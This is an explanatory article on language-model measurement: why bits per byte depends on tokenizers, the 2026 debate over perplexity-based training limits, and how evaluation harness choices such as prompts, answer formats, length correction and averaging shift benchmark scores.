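BPB does not work for masked models such as BERT. A tester could hide each token of a passage in turn, have the model predict it from the words on both sides and add up the losses, but the sum would not be the loss of the passage. In "San Francisco", for example, each word is easy to predict from the other, so both have almost no loss, and the total leaves out the loss from predicting that the writer would mention the city at all. A left-to-right model incurs that loss when it reaches "San". The masked model's total is therefore far too low to compare with a left-to-right model's. Researchers have to compare the two kinds on tasks instead, as Nityasya and colleagues did when they retrained BERT and GPT-1.

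### Is bits per byte neutral?

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) argues that even a correctly calculated BPB is not neutral between tokenizers, using an untrained model as the test case. Before training, a network initialised by modern methods gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

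Suppose tokenizer A has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and tokenizer B has one of 128,000, and that a model for each assigns equal probability to every token. A splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and B splits it into 200. A's model uses 14.97 bits per token, or 3.74 bits per byte (BPB), while B's uses 16.97 bits per token, or 3.39 BPB. B's score is 0.35 BPB lower, and so better, although neither model has learned anything. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token and reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel.

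Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the effect with byte-pair encoding. On English web text, the untrained model had its lowest BPB with a vocabulary of about 24,000. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese they found no best size up to 1.05 million. The method of building the vocabulary also mattered. SuperBPE, a 2025 method whose tokens can run across the spaces between words, had a BPB 0.88 lower than ordinary byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 200,000, also before training.

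Many researchers have called BPB neutral between tokenizers. The 2020 paper on the Pile, a large public training dataset, gives "its invariance to different tokenization schemes" as a reason for preferring BPB, and Pagnoni and colleagues called it "a tokenizer independent version of perplexity" in 2025. Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest for very small models, uses it to rank entries.

Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from text, so common words become single tokens while nonsense strings are split into several. A model that guesses evenly among those tokens therefore gives ordinary English a higher probability than gibberish, even though the network has learned nothing. The difference comes from the tokenizer, which contains some knowledge of English. Schaeffer and Koyejo contrast this with a tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes. Its vocabulary contains no knowledge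 of language, and a model that guesses evenly scores exactly 8 bits per byte (BPB) whatever the block length.

The head start therefore belongs to the whole model, tokenizer and network together, and BPB measures it correctly. This makes BPB suitable for choosing a model or comparing two training recipes, since nobody uses a network without its tokenizer. Two models that give every text the same probability also get the same BPB, however they split the text into tokens. Calling BPB neutral is misleading only when the question is how good the network is apart from its tokenizer, which BPB can't measure.

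Subtracting the head start creates a different problem. In the example, training lowers A's model from 3.74 to 0.866, a gain of 2.88, and B's from 3.39 to 0.822, a gain of 2.57. By this measure A's model does better, although B's predicts the passage better. A developer could raise the score by choosing a bad tokenizer, because a model that starts with a worse score has more room to improve.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure avoids such trade-offs. Ideally, a measure would give the best score only to a model that matches the true distribution of text, give equal scores to models that make the same predictions, and give equal scores to untrained models. Take two tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions, and suppose that the text follows the predictions of the first untrained model. Another model that uses the first tokenizer could make the same predictions as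 the second untrained model. This copy must score worse than the first untrained model, because only the true distribution gets the best score. It must also tie with the second untrained model, because their predictions are the same. The first untrained model therefore beats the second, so untrained models do not always tie. The proof assumes that both tokenizers can restore the original text.

Other measures used to compare tokenizers can disagree with BPB. In a 2024 study of vocabulary size, Tao and colleagues used the unigram-normalised loss, which subtracts the loss of a simple model that knows only how often each token occurs. In support of this measure, they reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which on a single text is BPB times a constant. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 results off the published chart and found that model size confounded the correlation. The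 models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both measures. Within a single model size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48, and it fell to 0.057 once they removed the differences between sizes. Bits per character was also best at the largest vocabulary that Tao and colleagues tried, 96,256, for every model size, while the unigram-normalised loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

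### Better prediction and better answers

A model with a lower BPB does not always answer more questions correctly. ARC, a set of school science questions, includes one about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. The correct answer is "breathing mask", and one wrong answer is "safety goggles". Suppose one model gives "breathing mask" a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong answers a total of 0.10, while another gives "breathing mask" 0.36 and "safety goggles" 0.40. The second model needs fewer bits to encode the correct answer (1.47 against 1.74), so its BPB on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong because it gives "safety goggles" a higher probability.

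Schaeffer and Koyejo separate these effects by splitting a model's loss on a correct answer into parts. The "format" part measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the listed answers, and the "decision" part measures how unlikely it is to choose the right one among them. A third part, for the exact wording, matters when an answer can take many forms, as a computer program can. In the example, the second model's format loss is one bit lower than the first's, but its decision loss is three-quarters of a bit higher. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on the decision part.

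They then scored 49 released models, from two collections in which researchers had varied the tokenizer, on four multiple-choice benchmarks in two formats. In every case, most of the difference in BPB between tokenizers came from the format part. The evidence is weaker for the format in which models had to name the letter of the answer, because none of them scored better than chance.

Results were similar for a larger set of 85 models, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers and tested on grammar, mathematics and programming. The correlation between BPB and score was +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two sets of programming problems, and −0.30 for mathematics. A negative correlation means that models with lower BPB did better, so most of the correlations were in the expected direction, but they were weak. This is partly due to noise, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4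 times as much between tokenizers as they would between repeated runs. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the grammar test was the least noisy and showed almost no correlation.

These models were small, with 1 to 1.6 billion parameters, and differed little except in their tokenizers. Measurements of open models from late 2026 show that BPB predicts ability much better when models differ widely in size and training.

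### The dispute over loss curves

The units used to report loss began to matter for policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which companies rarely disclose. He measured it on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

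Log-perplexity is another name for loss, and the figures below are in nats per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The proposal was that developers would not cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

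Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Several people questioned what the bend means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have made the earlier part of the curve look flatter than it was if the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord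 suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

Another objection is that the bend is real but has a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pre-training, then released the accumulated improvements at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. If so, the seven-fold speed-up partly reflects how slow the earlier period was, and is weak evidence of how fast the loss will fall next. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but thinks it should be the default unless another proves better.

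The bend also does not appear in two indices of benchmark performance. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason, which METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use more output tokens, and a measure of text prediction would miss this. METR offered this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

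### Tokens per word

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, David Manheim (2026) raised the most basic objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, which is that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Spreading the same total loss over more tokens gives a lower loss per token, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they were.

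The choice of tokenizer can change the loss per token substantially. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that one file of program code took 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 for Anthropic's newest tokenizer. Playcode sells coding tools and measured only this file. It puts the ratio for English prose at about 1.4. Suppose that one model from each company predicts the file equally well, with a total loss of 545 nats. The loss per token would be 0.80 for OpenAI's model, above the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki singled out, and 0.46 for Anthropic's, below it. The file has 2,888 characters. If each takes one byte, as is normal in program code, both models would score 0.27 BPB.

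OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by the number of bytes takes one line of code. Manheim complained that a developer who wants a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

A limit in nats per token would also be easy to evade. A developer whose next tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens would see a loss of 0.76 rise to 0.84 with no change in how well the model predicts text. At METR's estimate of the current pace, that would hide about six months of progress.

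### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

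If one tokenizer produces 1.7 times as many tokens as another, the same progress shows up as a yearly fall in loss per token that is 1.7 times smaller. Ratios are safer to compare, provided that the company keeps the same tokenizer and test text throughout. METR's factor of seven would be the same in any unit, while its figure of 0.156 a year depends on OpenAI's tokenizer. If the tokenizer changes partway through, loss per token can fall without any improvement in prediction. For example, Anthropic's previous tokenizer cut Playcode's file into 898 tokens, so moving to the newest one would by itself lower the loss per token on that file by about a quarter.

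Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Its main drawback is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. The table compares base-model losses with scores on AECI, a capability index, using Kaplan's figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

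| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

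o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Both comparisons are between models from the same company, so differences in tokens per word between companies do not affect them.

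Loss is more useful when the analysis takes later training into account. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on the same texts, adjusting for their tokenizers. The models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. All the text was newer than any model's training data. A simple formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in a capability index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (plausible range 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved over the period. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap on pre-training loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

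### What a shared measurement would need

Ivanov could compare models from different companies because the weights were public. Comparing closed models requires the companies to cooperate, and they must first all score the same bytes. OpenAI's private code is unsuitable because OpenAI's models may have trained on similar code by the same programmers. An independent organisation could collect text written after every model's training data ends, and keep it secret until the companies have run their models on it.

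The text used for the comparison should include several kinds of writing. Ord criticised OpenAI for using only code, since recent models train on more of it. Ivanov tried web pages, code and miscellaneous text, with three datasets in each mixture, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the result. Results from individual datasets sometimes differed more, so a small sample of one kind of text could still be misleading.

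Each company would report the log-probability of every token and the bytes it covers. The organisation could then calculate BPB itself and check that the bytes reproduce the original text, which would catch lossy normalisation. It would have to set the rules for start tokens, document endings and context length, measured in bytes. The companies would also need to agree on which checkpoint counts as the base model, since a company could otherwise report one saved earlier in training.

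None of this would show whether the reported probabilities are genuine. To check, an auditor would have to run the models or watch the company run them. A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse at predicting text. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities that matter. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be very capable. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. An auditor could look for models that do much better on benchmarks than their BPB predicts, although strong reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern.

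The measurement would therefore need to be paired with a test of the finished model. oaoage reports that Anthropic favours tracking several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

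## Running the same benchmark in the same way

Two models' benchmark scores may not be comparable even if both models were given the same questions. A benchmark supplies only questions, possible answers and an answer key. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, has to turn each question into a prompt and determine which answer to count as the model's. Harnesses do both steps differently, so the same weights can score 20 percentage points higher or lower depending on the harness.

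ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, includes the question "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?", with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Tracing this question through an evaluation harness shows where the scores start to differ.

### Wording and worked examples

The harness first writes the prompt. It may put "Question:" or "Q:" before the question, add a line naming the subject, and label the options "A." or "(A)". Spaces matter too, because Llama 2's tokenizer has one token for the letter A at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space. If each label starts a line and the answer follows "Answer:" and a space, the model has to predict a different token from the one beside the option. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard from Ai2, avoids this by putting a space before each label.

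A base model has no special training in answering questions, so it may continue the prompt with something that is not one of the answer options. Most testers therefore put a few example questions with their correct answers before the real question. A prompt with five examples is called "five-shot".

Examples can raise scores considerably. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Llama 2 13B scored 49.4% in Meta's paper, which used no examples, and 59.4% on a public leaderboard that used 25. Three models with about 7 billion parameters gained between five and seven points. Both sources scored full answers and corrected for length in the same way, but other details may have differed. Earlier studies cited by Gu and colleagues found that using more than five examples seldom changes scores much. The choice of examples also matters, because a model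 given four questions with the answer A may be more likely to choose A.

### Letters or full answers

The harness can list the four options and look for the letter B, or it can leave the options out and test how likely the model is to continue "Answer:" with "iron". The second method joins the question to each answer in turn, runs the model, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and picks the answer with the highest total. This takes up to four runs per question, while the first method gets the probabilities of all four letters from one run.

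Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this decision matters. They maintain lm-eval, the harness of the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They tested five base models on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. The prompts contained no worked examples. The full-answer version of MMLU was a hybrid that listed the options and then scored their full text.

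| Model | ARC-Challenge, full answers | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

Switching from full answers to letters on ARC-Challenge raised Mixtral's score by 24.6 points and lowered Falcon's by 14.3. Falcon trailed Llama 2 by about three points with full answers, roughly the margin of error for a single score, and by 17 points with letters. Falcon and GPT-NeoX scored about 25% with letters, which is what guessing would give.

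GPT-NeoX knew some of the answers on ARC-Easy, where it scored 72.4% with full answers but 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues looked at its output and found that it was not following the letter format. They point out that if letters had been the usual method when GPT-NeoX appeared, researchers might have blamed its training dataset, the Pile, and wasted a great deal of work and computing time. In a comparison of training data, a score near chance may only show that a model hasn't learned to use the format.

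Models learn the letter format during training. Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU and found that its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its full-answer scores.

For strong models, the full-answer format is less informative than the letter format. The model sees each answer without the others, so it cannot compare the four, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full answers. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most natural ending for a passage, is one exception. Most models do better on it with full answers because the task is close to ordinary text prediction.

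### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the test code. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at Berkeley wrote, while the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's. Stanford's harness, HELM, had a third version. All three used the same questions and five worked examples, but they scored answers differently:

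- Berkeley's code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored every other token.
- HELM took the model's most likely next token from the whole vocabulary, and counted the answer as wrong if it was anything but the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

The prompts also differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", and Berkeley's had no "Question:" label.

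| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came first under EleutherAI's code, four points ahead of LLaMA 65B, but third under Berkeley's, eight points behind LLaMA 65B. Falcon 7B was last under Berkeley's code and fifth under EleutherAI's. As in the ARC results, scoring full answers raised the weakest models' scores and lowered those of the strongest.

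Berkeley's and HELM's scores never differ by more than 2.4 points, so it mattered much less whether the harness compared the probabilities of the four answer letters or took the model's most probable next token. With an identical prompt, HELM's rule could only lower a score, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Falcon 40B's higher score under HELM must therefore have another cause, such as the prompt's wording.

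Users in a Hugging Face discussion thread reported that, besides the answer format, a tokenization problem in that version of EleutherAI's code lowered LLaMA's scores. The scores looked normal after two changes to the code. Such problems arise easily because a harness usually tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and then joins them. The result can differ from how the tokenizer would split the whole text, so the model has to predict tokens in a sequence that was rare in its training data. A space at the end of the prompt often causes this, and lm-eval now moves it to the start of the answer.

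EleutherAI changed its MMLU test to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

### Scoring free text

Closed models mostly don't return token probabilities, so testers have to let them write an answer and then extract the letter from it. The extraction rule may miss a correct answer if the model gives it in an unexpected form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own results for three models with HELM's on the same benchmarks. The two harnesses ranked the models differently on four benchmarks, which the study excluded on the grounds that the scores reflected compliance with the answer format more than ability. The typical gap between the two sets of scores was 25 points on the excluded benchmarks and 11 on the four free-text ones that it kept. Comparing rankings is a fairly crude test with only three models, because a small change in one score can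 reverse the order. Comparing probabilities is usually better for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions about how to answer.

### Correcting for answer length

Every additional token lowers the total probability of an answer, so a harness that compares full answers tends to favour short ones. The usual remedy is to divide each answer's loss by its length, but length can be measured in tokens or bytes.

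Suppose the question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the options are "insulin" and "a transporter protein". The second is correct. The model gives "insulin" a probability of about 1.8% and "a transporter protein" about 0.14%, which are losses of 4.0 and 6.6 nats. Including the space before each answer, they are 8 and 22 bytes long. One tokenizer splits them into one and three tokens, and another splits them into two and three.

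| Rule (lowest value wins) | "insulin" | "a transporter protein" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 4.0 | 6.6 | insulin |
| Loss per token, first tokenizer | 4.0 | 2.2 | a transporter protein |
| Loss per token, second tokenizer | 2.0 | 2.2 | insulin |
| Loss per byte, either tokenizer | 0.50 | 0.30 | a transporter protein |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row. Dividing by tokens gives a right answer with one tokenizer and a wrong one with the other, because splitting "insulin" into two tokens halves its loss per token. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so dividing by bytes gives the same answer with both.

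Gu and colleagues reject this as an argument for bytes. The correction only ranks the answers to one question, for one model with one tokenizer, so they think it doesn't matter that the ranking depends on the tokenizer. That is reasonable when a developer is testing a single model. But two models that assign the same probabilities to the answers should get the same score, and only the byte rule guarantees this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the byte rule favours "yes" because the word has one more letter than "no". This raised OLMo-1B's score from 51.3% to 56.0%, so Gu and colleagues use no correction on BoolQ.

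A third method, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), corrects for how common an answer is. The harness measures the answer's loss after the word "Answer:" alone and subtracts its loss after the full question. If "insulin" has a loss of 10 nats without the question and "a transporter protein" has 15, the question lowers these losses by 6.0 and 8.4 nats. The harness picks the longer answer because the question made it more likely by a larger factor.

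Gu and colleagues tried all of these rules on 15 base models. They count characters rather than bytes, but in plain English text the two counts are the same. The table gives the average scores on four tasks. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions, and PIQA covers everyday physical tasks.

| Task | No correction | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
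| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |

Normalising by tokens instead of characters changed scores by at most 2.2 points, so the tokenizer effect is small on average. Leaving out length normalisation lowered the HellaSwag score by 17 points, and PMI scoring raised the OpenBookQA score by 21 points but lowered the PIQA score by 13. No scoring rule is best on every benchmark, so a score for full answers is hard to interpret unless the tester names the rule.

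### Averaging over subjects

Finally, the harness combines the results. For MMLU it can count every question equally, or calculate a score for each subject and average the 57 scores. Suppose a model gets 90% right on a subject with 100 questions and 50% right on one with 900. Counting questions equally gives 54%, while counting subjects equally gives 70%.

Biderman and colleagues consider the first method correct because MMLU's official code uses it, and warn that the choice can shift results by several points. Gu and colleagues prefer the second, which counts small subjects as much as large ones. Across their 15 models, the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points, and usually by less than one. Even a difference that small could reverse the order of two models with close scores. The choice also makes a score hard to check. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, reported that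 averaging the subject scores did not give the MMLU figure that the Open LLM Leaderboard used, and Hugging Face replied that it processed the results with its own code.

Benchmark designers choose how much of each subject to include. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment with test sets that drew on subjects in different proportions. A model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

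### The OLMES standard

Because of these decisions, scores from different sources are not comparable. Gu and colleagues found ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral 7B of 54.9%, 55.5% and 60.0% in three sources, and measured 78.6% themselves. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but by 11 points in Meta's own figures for Llama 3.

OLMES fixes every step for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and Gu and colleagues publish the prompts, the code and a reason for each decision. The main rules are:

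- Each benchmark has one exact prompt, normally with "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it. Apart from MMLU's original opening line, there are no general instructions, so that a model's ability to follow instructions affects the score as little as possible.
- Every prompt contains the same five worked examples, which the team chose by hand from the training questions for their quality and for a balanced spread of answers.
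- Each benchmark has a fixed length correction for full answers. PMI is the rule where correct answers are often unusual phrases, as in OpenBookQA, and length in characters is the rule for most others.
- The harness runs both the letter format and the full-answer format, and reports the higher score.

The last rule lets one standard cover models of very different strength, because weak models score at chance with letters, while strong ones score lower with full answers. The table shows the scores of seven of the models in both formats, with their average OLMES score across all ten benchmarks.

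| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, full answers | OLMES average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 49.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 65.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 88.4 |

Reporting only the higher score suits someone choosing a model, but it can mislead a researcher looking for the cause of a gain. Ai2 announced that OLMo-7B-0424, an updated version of OLMo-7B, had improved by 24 points on MMLU. With every question counted equally, the letter score rose from 28.3% to 52.8%, but the full-answer score rose only from 40.7% to 42.4%. Most of the announced gain therefore came from learning to use the letter format rather than from knowing more answers. A controlled comparison should report both formats, because a model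 that has just learned the letter format will seem to have improved at everything at once.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

OLMES is now used mainly as part of larger test suites. *Signal and Noise* (2025) applies it within a set of 30 tasks and measures how well each task separates real differences between models from random variation. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses that method to build OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tasks, up from 11 for the previous Olmo models. Ai2 dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". It also used full test sets where it could, instead of the 1,000-question samples that OLMES allows. The team held out four benchmarks until the models were finished, so that it could not adjust its training to them.

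The suite also handles weak models differently from OLMES, which scores full answers when a model cannot use letters. Small models score at chance on mathematics and programming in any format, so OlmoBaseEval's "Easy" version measures BPB on the correct answers alone. This gives a usable signal for models of a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the scale at which Ai2 tests its data. However, the results on tokenizers and multiple-choice accuracy showed that a model can predict the correct answer better without ranking it above the wrong ones.

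The two kinds of score can also disagree in practice. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that read raw bytes with models that use an ordinary tokenizer, and tests question answering by ranking full answers. In one experiment, the tokenizer models passed text through their layers four times. They still had a slightly higher BPB than the byte models, but answered more questions correctly.

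Other researchers still mix formats. *OPDArena* (2026) scores HellaSwag by the passage endings, ARC-Challenge by full answers after the listed options, and MMLU by answer letters, with no worked examples for MMLU. The paper documents these choices, so others can rerun the tests, but its scores are not comparable with OLMES scores for the same benchmarks.

### One prompt or several

The reason to use one fixed prompt is to avoid mistaking a difference in testing for a difference between models. If each developer picks the best prompt for its own model, the scores partly reflect how many prompts each developer tried. Biderman and colleagues advise testers not to optimise prompts for a particular model, and to disclose how much prompt engineering they did. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM reran MMLU on the major models with standard prompts,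 and its scores tended to be lower than the developers' own.

Scores from a sensible fixed prompt also seem fairly stable. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks with their standard prompt, a reworded version, a version with three of the five examples replaced, and a version with both changes. Individual scores moved by up to 2.8 points, but the average over all four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score. They concluded that running four prompts was not worth four times the computing.

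Those variants all followed the same principles, and the models were all base models. Larger changes to the prompt can heavily favour one model. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) tested models on 50 real product and policy changes, asking them to choose one of five actions, such as shipping or delaying the change. With the original prompt, a Qwen model they had fine-tuned for their system scored 62%, and three leading commercial models scored between 38% and 46%. After they added a paragraph defining the five actions and discouraging hedging, the Qwen model scored 78% and the others between 66% and 80%, so most of its lead had come from the unclear original prompt. In a smaller test on 11 cases, the same Qwen model scored 73% with the prompt format it was trained for and 0% with a generic one. The benchmark is small, and one of the commercial models helped to decide the correct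 answers, but the gains on the 50 cases were too large to be chance.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in cybersecurity tests. Standardising the way eight benchmarks were run moved Google's Gemma-4 by three to seven places in the rankings on every one, but never moved GPT-5.4 by more than one place. Stanford's researchers had to make an exception too, using a different prompt for Anthropic's Claude than for all other models.

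A fixed public prompt also encourages people to train models to fit that prompt. Biderman and colleagues describe people who fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the characters that separate the examples. Running several prompts makes this harder and shows how much a score depends on wording. BigScience, a large research collaboration, did this and reported the spread of scores across prompts, and lm-eval now supports the method.

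The evidence favours a different rule for each kind of comparison. A person choosing a model for a job should test each candidate with its best prompt, trying the same number of prompts for each and choosing among them using questions that are not in the final test. Researchers who want to know whether a tokenizer or a data filter helped should use the same prompts for every model and report both answer formats. If the ranking changes between a few reasonable prompts, they should report that rather than choose one. In the *Augur* test, the remedy was to give every model the same clearer prompt.

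### Settings to record

The description "MMLU, five-shot" doesn't give enough information to rerun a test. Besides the model's commit hash and numerical precision, a tester needs to record the details listed in the table.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name, version and commit hash, and any local changes |
| Questions | Dataset version and split; for a sample, its size and seed (OLMES draws 1,000 questions with seed 1234) |
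| Prompt | The exact text, including spaces, line breaks and any start token or chat template |
| Worked examples | Their number, text and order |
| Answer format | Letters, full answers, or full answers after listed options |
| Scoring | Probability or generated text; for generated text, the sampling settings, stopping rule and extraction code |
| Length correction | None, tokens, bytes, characters or PMI, and whether the leading space counts |
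| Averaging | Over questions or over subjects |
| Input limit | Maximum length in tokens, and which part the harness cuts off |
| Hardware | Type of processor and batch size |

Hardware belongs on the list because it affects rounding, which can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Most of the other settings are already in the harness's configuration files, so testers can report them by publishing those files with the exact command. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* gave users such a command, tied to one version of EleutherAI's code and one revision of the model. Testers should also save the raw answers, as with models behind an interface.

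## Telling a real difference from noise

Two models' scores can differ by a point or two through chance alone. Even with the same harness and settings, a different set of questions or another training run would have given different scores. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than chance would produce, and chance enters a comparison in six places.

| Source of variation | What would change in a repeat | How to measure it |
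|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions of the same kind | A formula, from a single test |
| Sampled answers | Other random choices while the model writes | Run the test several times |
| Rounding | Another batch size or processor | Repeat the test on a different set-up |
| Training seed | Other starting weights and data order | Train the model again |
| Checkpoint | Saving the weights slightly earlier or later | Test the last several checkpoints |
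| Fine-tuning seed | Other random choices in fine-tuning | Fine-tune again |

Someone choosing between two published models only needs to account for noise from the choice of questions, the sampling of answers and the rounding of scores, because the weights are already fixed. Someone claiming that one training recipe beats another also has to account for variation between training seeds and between checkpoints.

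### Error bars over questions

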